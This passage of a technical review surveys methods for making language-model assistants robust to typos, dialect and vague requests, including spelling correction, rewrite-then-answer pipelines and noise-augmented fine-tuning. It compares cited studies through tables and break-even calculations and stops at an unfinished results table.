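One alternative, ensembling, has the model write five corrected versions of the instruction, runs the task with each and takes a majority vote. Another, representation alignment, trains a LoRA to make the activations for a damaged instruction closer to those for the clean one. A third, perplexity smoothing, replaces the most important words with words that make the instruction most predictable. The losses below are percentages of the accuracy with a clean instruction.

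| Method | Loss, altered letters | Loss, replaced words | Average cut in the loss | Accuracy, clean instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – | 80.1 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% | 79.3 |
| Ensembling | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 80.0 |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% | 79.8 |
| Self-denoising, one round | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% | 80.0 |
| Self-denoising, iterative | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% | 80.0 |
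| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterative | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% | 79.1 |

For typos, the column on altered letters matters most. Iterative self-denoising without any training did best there. It recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy, raising it from roughly 74% to 79%, with almost no loss on clean text. The fine-tuned version has the best average only because it handles replaced words better, and those are not typos. Running several rounds took more calls and did only slightly better than one.

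Perplexity smoothing corrects spelling from context alone. Because it doesn't use the letters the writer typed, it can substitute a different word that fits, and it made the losses worse.

A template is easier to correct than a user's message because it is short and conventional, and a developer can correct it once and reuse it for every request. Few experiments test correction on the question itself. Wali and Nisioi tested this with GPT-5.4, and Zhu and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B on English questions with typos in 10% of words. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, used a Korean grammar corrector called KoGEC to correct the input to four small models. All three teams used programs to generate the errors. The last column shows how much of the performance gap between clean and misspelled text was closed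 by correction.

| Experiment | Clean | Misspelled | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wali and Nisioi: academic questions | 79 | 74 | 76 | 40% |
| Wali and Nisioi: maths | 58 | 49 | 49 | 0% |
| Wali and Nisioi: whether one sentence follows from another | 73 | 64 | 66 | 22% |
| Zhu and colleagues: yes/no questions on a passage, wrong keys | 83 | 73 | 76 | 30% |
| Zhu and colleagues: the same, swapped letters | 83 | 73 | 72 | −10% |
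| Zhu and colleagues: maths, wrong keys | 81 | 65 | 67 | 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues: maths, swapped letters | 81 | 67 | 63 | −29% |
| Lee and Lee: exam questions, wrong keys (average of four models) | 47.3 | 44.0 | 43.1 | −25% |
| Lee and Lee: the same, swapped letters | 47.3 | 43.1 | 42.3 | −19% |

These results are much weaker than those for templates. The best are for Hausa, where the corrector was trained on the same kind of error it had to correct. It helped most with finding names in a text, a task not shown in the table. Errors lowered the F1 score (out of 1) from 0.64 to 0.19, and correction raised it to 0.37.

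The English tests are too small to show whether the spell-checker helps or hurts. Zhu and colleagues used 100 questions in each of four conditions, and with the spell-checker the number of correct answers rose by three, fell by one, rose by two and fell by four, for no net change over 400 questions. Even the drop of four could not be statistically significant, because McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125 even if those were the only answers that changed.

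Nor could any spelling corrector close the whole maths gap, because this typo program, unlike MulTypo, also changed numbers, and a wrong number looks as valid as the right one. With swapped letters, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when the typos changed a number, compared with 33% when they didn't.

Zhu and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B to repair the text itself before answering. It then got eight more maths questions right in the wrong-key condition, but accuracy on the yes/no questions fell from 73% to 13%. They attribute the drop to the model rewriting the passage that the question depends on. This can't be the whole explanation, because guessing would get about half of such questions right. Many of the replies probably contained no usable yes or no. When a 70-billion-parameter model repaired the text instead, accuracy on the yes/no questions with wrong keys recovered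 fully, but the repair made no difference in the other three conditions.

When text correction fails, wrong guesses are a more likely cause than the one Zhu and colleagues propose. Their dictionary corrector restored only 67–70% of the damaged words, with a false-repair rate of 22–25%. It significantly improved accuracy in none of eight tests and significantly lowered it in one. They argue that repairs fail because a typo disturbs both the tokens and how the model spreads its attention over them, and each remedy fixes only one of the two. But correctly restored text fixes both, as their own token experiment shows.

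The Korean corrector, KoGEC, lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and typo type, though it reduced accuracy on clean questions by at most 0.1 points. It was a poor match for the typos. Its makers designed it mainly for grammar and spacing errors, but Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong key often produces a different valid syllable.

A corrector may also add little, because models can already work out some misspelled words from context. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that help them do this. A corrector therefore helps only with words the model would have misread, and those tend to be hard for the corrector too.

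### Where correctors go wrong

Correctors that check words one at a time can't catch real-word errors like "form" for "from", and normalizers miss some of them too. In Hausa, joining "ba shi" into "bashi" turns a sentence meaning "the food is not delicious" into one meaning "food bought on credit is delicious". Wali and Nisioi found that their best model tended to leave such errors uncorrected because the sentence still made sense.

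Names and product terms have the opposite problem, since they look like errors but are correct. The model name "Qwen" is two edits away from "when", so a corrector whose dictionary lacks it could change it to "when". The Hausa normalizer changed the place name "Pridnestrovie" to "Pridnistria", a spelling from another language.

Spelling correction can go wrong on code, formulas and quotations. On Korean maths problems, KoGEC returned empty text or endless repetition even when the input was clean, so Lee and Lee left it out of that test. In *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model* (2025), a language model given no worked examples looked for misspellings in code-like specifications, and 18% of the words it flagged were not misspelled. If someone asks whether "recieve" is spelled correctly, correcting the quoted word changes the answer from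 no to yes.

Some input methods produce errors that look nothing like the intended word. People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, and software converts the sounds into characters. "Sanka" can become the word for "participation" or "oxidation". Both are valid words and they have no characters in common, so a corrector that searches for similar-looking words will never list the right one unless it first converts the text back into sounds.

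In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) measured how these errors affect accuracy but did not test any correction. They gave 11 models 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell only slightly with wrong homophones, from 0.609 to 0.605, but it fell to 0.562 when two keystrokes were swapped and to 0.542 when one keystroke was wrong. A slip like "sanak" makes the input software produce unrelated characters and a stray "k". Reconstructing garbled keystrokes is therefore where a Japanese corrector could help most. The study may slightly understate the effect of homophone errors, because the researchers swapped only words on a short fixed list, and many questions may not have contained one.

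Correctors also mistake deliberate spellings for errors. A corrector could change "finna", an AAE word for "about to", to "final", which is only two edits away, and "I'm final cook dinner" is harder to understand than the original. Some words also have more than one standard spelling, as Sperduti and Moreo point out with "labor" and "labour". Assistants can often understand unconventional spellings without correction. Most of the models in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) could name the standard form of every unconventional spelling in the test. Correcting those spellings would remove whatever they convey about the writer without making the message clearer to the model.

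### The break-even point

Whether a corrector helps overall depends on how often messages contain typos and how much each kind of outcome matters. The values in this example are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of messages that contain typos | 20% |
| r | Correction rate: share of those messages that the corrector repairs | 70% |
| f | False-correction rate: share of clean messages that it wrongly changes | 1% |
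| g | Accuracy gained on a repaired message | 3 points |
| h | Accuracy lost on a wrongly changed message | 30 points |

The harm h is much larger than the gain g because the model can often work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but a false correction gives it a wrong word that reads naturally and shows no sign of an error.

The corrector helps overall if e × r × g is greater than (1 − e) × f × h. In 10,000 messages, it gains 2,000 × 0.7 × 0.03 = 42 right answers on the messages with typos and loses 8,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 24 on the clean ones. If it wrongly changes 2% of clean messages instead of 1%, it loses 48 and does more harm than good. The break-even rate is:

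f = (e × r × g) / ((1 − e) × h) = 0.0042 / 0.24 = 1.75%

With the false-correction rate held at 1%, the corrector pays off only if more than 12.5% of messages contain typos.

A spelling corrector has less room for error when the assistant is stronger. ChatGPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 points on academic questions with typos in 10% of words. If g is 0.8 points, the break-even rate drops to about 0.5%.

That standard is demanding because small error rates per word add up. A corrector that wrongly changes one correct word in a thousand will alter about 2% of 20-word messages and about 39% of messages that include a 500-word document. The calculation slightly favors the corrector because it ignores false corrections in messages that contain typos.

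The one-point limit suggested earlier for losses on clean messages would not catch this problem. A false-correction rate of 2% lowers results on clean messages by only 0.6 points, yet in this example that loss outweighs everything the corrector gains. Testers should therefore weight the clean and noisy results by how common each kind of message is among their users.

### Limiting the harm

A confidence threshold is the most direct safeguard. If the corrector is right with probability q, a replacement is worth making when q × g > (1 − q) × h, or equivalently when q > h / (g + h). With the illustrative values, the threshold is 91%, or 97% for the stronger assistant. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so developers need to check them on real messages. A threshold also doesn't make a weak corrector useful. Zhu and colleagues tried a cautious version that allowed one edit instead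 of two and made no correction when it had no good candidate. It restored only slightly more of the damaged words, 69.9% compared with 67.0%.

Another option is to run the corrector only on messages that probably contain typos. Lee and Lee trained a simple detector on the models' activations. Given a misspelled question and a clean one, the detector rated the misspelled one as more likely to contain typos 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, even for types of typo it had not seen in training. They used it to decide when a model should reason at length before answering, and did not try it with a corrector. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which is rarely available for commercial assistants.

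Protected spans are parts of the message that the corrector may not change. Agrawal and colleagues protected the answer labels by listing them in the prompt. A more reliable method is to replace code, quotations, links, numbers and known names with placeholders before correction, then restore the originals afterwards. This prevents many of the worst false corrections with almost no extra work, though it can't protect a name the program doesn't recognise.

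A developer can also send the model both the original message and the corrected one, so that the model can reject a bad correction. This roughly doubles the length of the message. The nearest evidence comes from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on maths problems with an invisible character inserted after every character. When told to remove the noise first, Qwen3-30B wrote out the problem in its reply, with the noisy version still in its context. Its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.8%, compared with 95.6% on clean text. Real typos may be harder to undo, because the invisible characters left every original letter in place.

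Access to the original text did not always protect the model from errors in its own restatement. In a run without the instruction and with extended reasoning turned off, the model got 93% of problems right when it restated them correctly, 28% when its restatement contained errors, and 33% when it didn't restate them. Harder problems may have caused both the faulty restatements and the wrong answers, but the figures give little reason to expect a model to recover from a bad correction just because it can see the original.

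If the model gets both the original and the corrected message, the corrector should mark the specific words that may be misspelled rather than give a general warning that the text may contain typos. When Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a general warning, its accuracy fell by 4 to 15 percentage points in every condition.

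## Rewriting the message and then answering it

Rewrite-then-answer restates the whole message in clear standard English before answering it, so it can handle typos, dialect and awkward wording together. A spelling corrector can't help with a sentence in African American English (AAE) or a confusing request that is spelled correctly. But rewriting can also do more damage than a corrector, because a model that can reword the whole message may change what the user asked for.

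### Three versions and what they cost

The version that uses the least compute is a single prompt that tells the assistant to restate the message and then answer it, so the original stays in its context while it writes the answer. The next version uses a separate call, in which one model rewrites the message and the assistant answers the rewrite. The rewriter can be a smaller model, but the assistant no longer has the user's own words unless the developer includes them. The version that uses the most compute adds a review, in which a model compares the answer with the original message and sends the answer back for revision if the two don't match.

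The table shows roughly how many tokens each version uses for a conversation of 3,000 tokens, a new message of 50, an answer of 400 and a review comment of 100. These lengths are invented, and the table doesn't count the tokens in the instructions.

| Version | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 3,050 | 400 |
| Restate and answer in one prompt | 1 | 3,050 | 450 |
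| Separate rewriting call | 2 | 6,100 | 450 |
| With review, answer accepted | 3 | 9,550 | 550 |
| With review, one revision | 5 | 16,550 | 1,050 |

In a long conversation, most of the computation goes into rereading the history at each call. The user also waits longer, because the answer can't begin until the rewrite is finished.

### Two results on dialect that seem to conflict

Lin and colleagues tried the single prompt on ReDial, their set of reasoning problems in AAE and standard English. Scores generally rose on both versions, but AAE scores with the prompt stayed below standard English scores without it, even though that comparison gives only AAE speakers the extra help. The replies also tended to use more tokens, so AAE speakers would pay more and still get worse answers.

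The standard English problems contained no dialect to translate, so the improvement on them must have another cause. The model probably did better because it went over each problem once more before answering, which presumably explains some of the improvement on AAE too.

With a single prompt, the same model that misreads the message also has to restate it. GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed the instruction to name the function python_function. A restatement based on that reading would omit the name, and the code would fail its tests even if it were otherwise correct.

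Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, report a much better result with the most expensive version. In their main test, PrivacyQA, a model sees a question and a passage from an app's privacy policy and decides whether the passage answers the question. Their system has two "agents", each of which is a language model with its own prompt:

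1. The dialect agent gets a short description of the dialect's pronunciation, grammar, vocabulary and culture, and translates the question into standard English.
2. The privacy agent labels the passage relevant or irrelevant to the translated question and explains why.
3. The dialect agent checks the label and the explanation against the original question, and agrees or disagrees.
4. If it disagrees, the privacy agent reconsiders. This can happen at most twice.

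The scores are F1, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of passages labelled relevant that are relevant, and recall R is the share of relevant passages that the model found. With GPT-4o-mini, the largest difference among standard English and five other dialects fell from .093 to .025, a reduction of 73%. The table lists that result with the study's other GPT-4o-mini scores. "Eight examples" means the prompts included eight worked examples.

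| Setup | Standard English | Lowest of the five dialects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | .394 | .301 | .093 |
| Translate and answer | .532 | .527 | .005 |
| Translate, answer and review | .601 | .576 | .025 |
| Eight examples, no translation | .605 | .547 | .058 |
| Eight examples, translate and answer | .608 | .573 | .035 |
| Eight examples, translate, answer and review | .611 | .592 | .019 |

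(The appendix gives .610 for standard English in the third row, which would make that difference .034.)

### How much of the improvement comes from translation

The score on standard English questions rose from .394 to .532 before any review. Translation can't explain this, because those questions were already in standard English. The likely cause is the new answering prompt, which defines "relevant" and "irrelevant" and asks for an explanation before the label. That prompt may also have narrowed the gap between dialects. Klisura and colleagues never tested the new prompt on untranslated questions, so the gap's drop from .093 to .005 reflects both translation and a better prompt.

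Better prompting narrows the gap even without translation. Eight worked examples reduced the difference to .058 and raised the score for standard English slightly above its score in the full system.

The rows with eight examples come closest to isolating the effect of translation. Standard English scored .605 without the translation step and .608 with it, so the answering part was about equally good in both. With translation, the gap between standard English and dialect fell 40%, from .058 to .035. An appendix lists lower dialect scores for the prompt without translation, which would make the starting gap .070 and the reduction 50%.

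Even these shares may be too high. Klisura and colleagues tested about 50 varieties, and their main tables show the five with the lowest average scores before the remedy. Some of the five probably scored low partly by chance and would have moved closer to the rest on a second run even without the remedy. The appendix also reports scores for AAE, separately from the rural AAE among the five. Standard English scored .046 higher than AAE with the plain prompt and .031 to .040 higher after the full process, depending on which standard English score is right.

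The dialect text is a bigger problem because a program called Multi-VALUE produced all of it by applying grammar rules to standard English questions. One of its AAE questions reads "gon for me test results be shared with any third party?", which the dialect agent turned back into standard English. A translator that can undo such rules may still struggle with the phrasing people choose themselves. On ReDial, AAE generated by rules generally lowered models' scores much less than AAE written by its speakers. Klisura and colleagues found that a long process nearly equalised scores on artificial dialect, while Lin and colleagues found that a short one left a gap on real dialect, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

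### What the review and the dialect description add

The average score across all varieties rose from .53 after one translated pass to .59 after review. Klisura and colleagues attribute this to the dialect agent catching subtle misunderstandings of dialect. But standard English gained at least .069 from the review, more than the average, and the review widened the difference between dialects from .005 to .025. The review prompt describes the dialect agent as knowledgeable about privacy policies and includes the passage, so the agent can simply judge whether the label is right. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any second agent check the answer.

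The reviewer overrode the first answer in 23.0% of cases. Of these overrides, 63.4% corrected an error and 24.1% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, or about 146 corrections and 55 new errors per 1,000 cases. With eight examples, the reviewer overrode 31.75% of answers, and 72.1% of those overrides helped while 18.7% hurt. That would be a net gain of about 170 right answers per 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with average F1 rising only from .577 to .597.

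The review can also lower scores on standard English. With eight examples, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from .581 on standard English without the agents to .533 with the full process, while its score on rural AAE rose from .549 to .606. The largest difference was then .073, this time in favor of AAE.

Klisura and colleagues conclude that explicit knowledge of the dialect is critical, but their experiment doesn't establish that describing its features in the prompt improves translation. After one pass, GPT-4o-mini averaged .577 with the description and .521 when the prompt said only that the agent was an expert in English dialects. After review, the difference was much smaller, .597 against .589. Results in the appendix also suggest a different explanation for the one-pass difference. Removing the descriptions lowered the one-pass score on standard English from .608 to .518, a larger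 fall than the average, and the model can't have needed a list of dialect features to understand those questions. Adding a description takes little effort, but an assistant would first have to identify the user's dialect.

The claim that translation itself closes the gap is therefore unproven. On dialect text generated by rules, translation may close 40% to 50% of the gap, and the rest of the published improvement could come from better prompts and rechecking the answer.

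In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of translation alone on real questions. They used a classifier to find 647 questions with features of African American English on a medical advice site and had GPT-5-mini translate them into standard English. Six search programs then looked for the doctor's original reply among 112,165 replies. A search scores 1 if the right reply comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

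| Search program | Lead of standard English over AAE | Gain from translating the AAE questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | .091 | .044 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | .077 | −.005 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | .064 | .000 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | .062 | −.004 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | .040 | .023 |
| BGE-large | .034 (may be chance) | .032 |

Translation closed about half the gap for Llama-Nemotron and BM25 and made no measurable difference for Qwen, OpenAI and Octen. These results probably understate how well translation deals with dialect itself. The AAE and standard English questions came from different patients with different complaints, so part of each gap may exist because some complaints are harder to match with a reply, which translation can't change. The translator may also have lost medical details, which would hide some of its benefit.

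### Rewriting unclear requests

Many messages in standard English also need rewriting because they are too vague to answer well. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took 4,927 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection in which users had shown dissatisfaction with a reply. A rewriter saw each conversation and restated the message that had led to that reply. A chatbot answered the restated message, and GPT-4o judged whether the new reply was better than the original.

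When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering, the new reply beat the original 79.6% of the time. This overstates the benefit of rewriting, because Sarkar and colleagues did not have GPT-4o answer the original messages, and some of the wins may come from using a better chatbot. When Llama-3-8B did the rewriting, switching the answering model from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o raised the win rate from 36.5% to 58.9%. The sample also contained only replies that had already disappointed someone, and a second attempt at those will often look better even without a rewrite.

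GPT-4o also judged much more decisively than people did. On a sample of 100 conversations, it gave the most extreme scores in 82% of cases and never called a tie. The human judges, who were authors on the study, gave extreme scores in 12% and called a tie in 23%. Without the ties, they agreed moderately well with GPT-4o about which reply was better.

The study is more reliable as a comparison of rewriters, because GPT-4o answered the rewritten messages from all of them. Its replies beat the logged replies 79.6% of the time when it used its own rewrites, 66.8% with those of the small model Ministral-3B, and 58.9% with those of Llama-3-8B. Using a cheaper rewriter therefore lowers quality. If GPT-4o would have beaten the logged replies 60% of the time by answering the original messages, Llama's rewrites added nothing.

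The human judges also found that 74% of the rewrites strongly preserved the user's intent, 21% somewhat preserved it, and 5% preserved it less than that. They found assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations and considered them very plausible in 65% of those. About a quarter of all the rewrites rested on assumptions that the judges thought less than very plausible. In one losing case, the rewriter had assumed that the user had Excel 2016, and in another, that the user wanted the results in a DataFrame, a table format in Python.

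Such a guess can improve the answer while making it less relevant. A question about "Excel 2016" gets a more specific reply than one about "Excel", and a judge who doesn't know which version the user has may prefer it. Sarkar and colleagues found no clear link between how plausible the assumptions were and whether the judge preferred the new reply. They suggest that early in a conversation, when there is little context, the assistant should ask a question instead of guessing.

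Most rewrites that kept the user's intent only reorganised or shortened the message. Among software requests, rewrites that lost the intent often tried to make the message more specific or spell out the user's goal. A developer who wants robustness to wording can therefore tell the rewriter to tidy the message and add nothing. The prompt in this study also lets the rewriter report that no change is needed, and requires it to list every assumption and rate how plausible each one is. An assistant could show that list to the user, or reject any rewrite that lists an assumption.

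The rewriter also made cruder mistakes. Given a message that began with "modify:", it carried out the modification instead of rewriting the request. When users asked for explicit or inappropriate writing, it often replaced the request with an acceptable but different one.

### Rewriting only where failure is likely

As with spelling correction, a stronger assistant has less to gain and more to lose, because a rewrite can break an answer that was already right. Suppose that the assistant answers a share A of requests correctly, and that rewriting fixes a share a of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones. Then:

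change in accuracy = (1 − A) × a − A × b

In an invented example, rewriting messages fixes 20% of an assistant's wrong answers (a) and spoils 3% of its right ones (b). An assistant that is right 60% of the time then gains 8.0 percentage points and loses 1.8, so rewriting helps. One that is right 95% of the time gains 1.0 and loses 2.85, so rewriting makes it worse. The more accurate assistant could still benefit if it rewrote only the requests it would otherwise get wrong.

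*SQLSpace* (Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on systems that turn a question into SQL, the language of database queries. GPT-4o first described each question by 121 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wording is ambiguous. A classifier trained on a system's earlier successes and failures then predicted whether that system would fail on the question. If the classifier predicted failure, GPT-4o rewrote the question to remove the feature most closely linked to failure.

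| Questions answered correctly | CodeGemma-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Without rewriting | 31.2% | 23.5% |
| With one rewrite | 31.9% | 24.3% |
| If any of three rewrites works | 37.7% | 30.8% |

One rewrite gained 11 or 12 questions out of 1,534, which could be luck if many other answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The last row looks better because a question counts as solved if any of its three rewrites succeeds. A deployed system couldn't pick out the successful rewrite this way because it doesn't have the right answer. The comparison also gives the original question only one attempt, and three attempts might have raised its score too.

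Srikanth and colleagues blame the rewriting, because for many questions the prediction was right but no rewrite produced correct SQL. The prediction was weak too. By their breakdown, the classifier was right on 66.5% of questions for CodeGemma and 69.9% for DeepSeek-Coder, while always predicting failure would have been right on 68.8% and 76.5%. The experiment leaves open whether a good predictor would make selective rewriting worthwhile. This predictor was also expensive, because GPT-4o had to judge the features of every question before the smaller model ran.

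### What a rewrite loses in a long conversation

A long conversation gives the rewriter more context to use. With GPT-4o in both roles, Sarkar and colleagues' new replies won 78.3% of the time in conversations shorter than five turns and 83.0% in longer ones. But a long conversation also contains more information that the rewriter can leave out by mistake. A message such as "do it again but shorter" is unclear without the history, so the rewriter has to gather requirements from many earlier messages and identify which still apply.

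Suppose a user asks for a nut-free vegetarian dinner for four for under $60, then changes the number of people to six. After getting a menu, the user replies, "nah thats too fancy, do somethin my lil cousins would eat". A rewriter turns that reply into "Suggest a simple, child-friendly vegetarian dinner for four people, costing under $60, with ingredients from one supermarket." The new message reads well but has several faults.

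| The conversation | The rewrite | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| No nuts | No mention | Dropped constraint |
| Six people, changed from four | Four people | Outdated value |
| The user has just rejected a menu | No mention | Lost context |
| Nothing about where to shop | One supermarket | Invented constraint |
| Relaxed and joking | Formal | Lost tone |

The dropped constraint could be dangerous if a cousin has an allergy. The lost tone matters less for a menu, but it would matter a great deal if the user wanted help with a text message to a friend. The user's wording would then be part of the task, so the rewriter should leave it untouched and restate only the instruction around it.

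The harm these faults do depends on what the assistant sees. If it sees only the rewrite, the nut restriction is lost. If it also sees the conversation, it may recover the restriction, but it then has to choose between "four" in the latest message and "six" in an earlier one, and the latest message will often look like a correction.

Assistants can mishandle changed requirements even without a rewriter. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a study of AI agents in long conversations, reports that agents often correctly dropped a goal the user had withdrawn. But when users replaced a value in tasks that required calling software functions, agents commonly put the new value in the wrong place. In the dinner example, that would be like changing the budget to $6 instead of the number of guests to six. A rewriter also has to decide what a change applies to, and the assistant then treats the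 result as the user's own words.

### Comparing the rewrite with the original

A developer can catch many of these faults by listing the requirements in both versions and comparing them. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) represents what the user wants at any point as a set of commitments, S, and the lists can take the same form. The paper counts the user as having changed course if the later set lacks a commitment from the earlier one (S_pre ⊈ S_post). The rewrite has to match the latest set, because checking it against everything the user has said would restore requirements the user has withdrawn.

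With O as the set from the original conversation and R as the set from the rewrite, the check runs as follows:

1. A model lists O as pairs of a name and a value, such as "guests: 6" and "nuts: none", with tone and format included.
2. In a separate call, a model lists R from the rewrite alone, so that it can't fill in missing items from the conversation.
3. A program compares the two. Pairs only in O are dropped requirements, pairs only in R are inventions, and a name with two different values is a change.
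4. If the lists differ, the assistant answers the original message or asks the user about the difference.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a benchmark of misunderstandings between users and agents, represents shoppers' requests as pairs of this kind. In one example, a faulty restatement turns "Find the winner" into a request for the winner "of the 2025 tournament". The check would flag the year as invented. The benchmark also runs the faulty and the true request to confirm that their results differ, and in one case they return 7 and 6 products. An assistant that searches a shop or database can test a rewrite the same way, since different results show that the new wording has changed something that matters.

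An invention can be harder to recognise when something in the user's history supports it. *WeFair* (2026), a study of rewriting for video search, discusses a user who types "crepe cake" and whose recent searches suggest they want videos of people eating. Adding "dairy-free" would be an invention, because nothing in the history supports it. Adding "how to make" has some support, because the user once watched recipe videos, but it changes the task. Leaving the search as typed avoids both errors but still fails the user if the search needed clarifying. Counting only errors in rewrites would therefore give the best score to a rewriter that never changes anything, so a tester has to measure the answers as well.

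Simple programs can catch some faults without another model call. They can check that every number, name, link and quoted passage in the message also appears in the rewrite, and that the length hasn't changed much. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used such checks when translating prompts from standard English into AAE. All the numbers survived, and the middle 90% of translations were between 4% shorter and 7% longer than the originals. The paper also reviewed all 546 distinct pieces of translated text, since a sentence can keep its numbers and its length and still reverse a comparison.

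Programs can also detect when a rewriter returns something other than a rewrite. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) discarded 16 of 17,495 translations from AAE. A safety filter had blocked ten, five had commentary attached, and one was empty. In such cases the assistant can answer the original message instead. The low failure rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a fluent mistranslation would pass these checks.

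Comparing lists can similarly miss errors in rewriting dialect. If the model that lists the requirements misreads an AAE sentence the same way the rewriter did, the two lists will match. A developer can find such errors only by having speakers of the dialect compare a sample of messages with their rewrites.

A faithful rewrite doesn't guarantee a faithful answer either. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) defines a "knows-but-violates" rate, which counts conversations in which a model can restate the user's constraints accurately but breaks them in its work. It looks for this failure under pressure from requests such as "Make it more novel". The assistant in the dinner example could restate "no nuts" correctly and still suggest a pesto made with pine nuts, so the final check should compare the answer itself with O.

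## Fine-tuning on misspelled and garbled text

In noise-augmented fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on requests that contain errors until it answers them as it would answer clean ones. The assistant can then read each message as the user typed it. This avoids the extra tokens and delay of correcting or rewriting every message, which can also change what the person wrote. The developer has to repeat the training whenever the underlying model changes.

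### The recipe

1. Choose errors that resemble the ones users make.
2. Put those errors into the prompts of ordinary training examples and leave the answers clean.
3. Decide what share of the examples to corrupt.
4. Train the model, usually with LoRA, and train a second copy on the same examples without the errors.
5. Test both copies on clean inputs, on the errors used in training, and on types of error left out of training.

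Fine-tuning on clean examples also changes a model, so the second copy shows how much of any change comes from the errors. The last test shows whether the model has learned to read damaged text in general or only the typos that one program produces.

A training example changes like this:

| Version | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | List three ways to save water at home. | Take shorter showers, fix dripping taps... |
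| Useful corruption | Lsit three wasy to save watr at home. | Take shorter showers, fix dripping taps... |
| Harmful corruption | List three ways to save at home. | Take shorter showers, fix dripping taps... |

The last version has lost the word "water", so nobody could tell that the request is about water and not money. Training on many such examples rewards the model for guessing details that the user never gave.

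For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how improbable the model found the desired answer. With a noisy prompt x̃ and a clean answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it is:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x̃, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the answer tokens only. The typos in x̃ affect the prediction, but the model is not trained to predict them, so it learns to read typos without learning to write them. If the answer contains an error, however, the model is trained to produce it.

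*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two kinds of damage on GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. In one condition, 20% to 40% of the training inputs had typos in about a tenth of their words. In another, the same share of examples had a wrong answer, such as "negative" for a positive review. These are the scores at 40%, all on clean test inputs:

| Task and model | Clean training | Typos in inputs | Wrong answers |
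|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment of reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions on a passage, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 49.7 |
| Questions on a passage, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 73.9 |
| English to French, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 42.7 |
| English to French, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 50.4 |

Wrong answers did far more damage than typos in the inputs. The comparison doesn't cover correct answers that contain spelling mistakes, which would probably harm accuracy less but would teach the model to misspell.

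Training on typos raised scores in only 12 of the 27 combinations of task, model and typo rate, although the study describes typos as mostly improving performance. Apart from one 8-point gain that looks like a misprint, every score was within about 2 points of the score from clean training. Typos in the training inputs therefore did little harm to performance on clean requests. The study didn't test on noisy requests, so it doesn't show whether the typos help there.

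### A large test with six kinds of error

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, ran that experiment at the University of Sheffield. They combined three public collections of instructions and responses into 122,806 examples: 52,002 from GPT4-Alpaca, 55,793 from Super-Natural Instructions and 15,011 from Dolly. They then made five versions of this set, with errors in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. They added no errors to any accompanying text, such as a paragraph to summarize.

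The corrupted examples were divided equally among six kinds of damage:

- deleting common function words such as "the" and "of"
- moving 25% of the words to different positions
- deleting 25% of the words at random
- replacing 25% of the words with guesses from BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks
- inserting extra words chosen by BERT, about one for every four in the original
- misspelling 25% of the words by dropping, adding, swapping or replacing a letter

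The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models without instruction tuning: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They used LoRA for the smaller two and QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to save memory, for the larger two. They trained each model on the examples once, using a single H100 GPU.

The test questions came from MMLU, the set of academic questions described earlier, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The MMLU prompts included five worked examples. The BBH prompts included three and had the model reason step by step. "Noisy" means that every test instruction had one of the six kinds of damage. These are the results for Qwen 7B:

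| Share of training instructions corrupted | MMLU, clean | MMLU, noisy | BBH, clean | BBH, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
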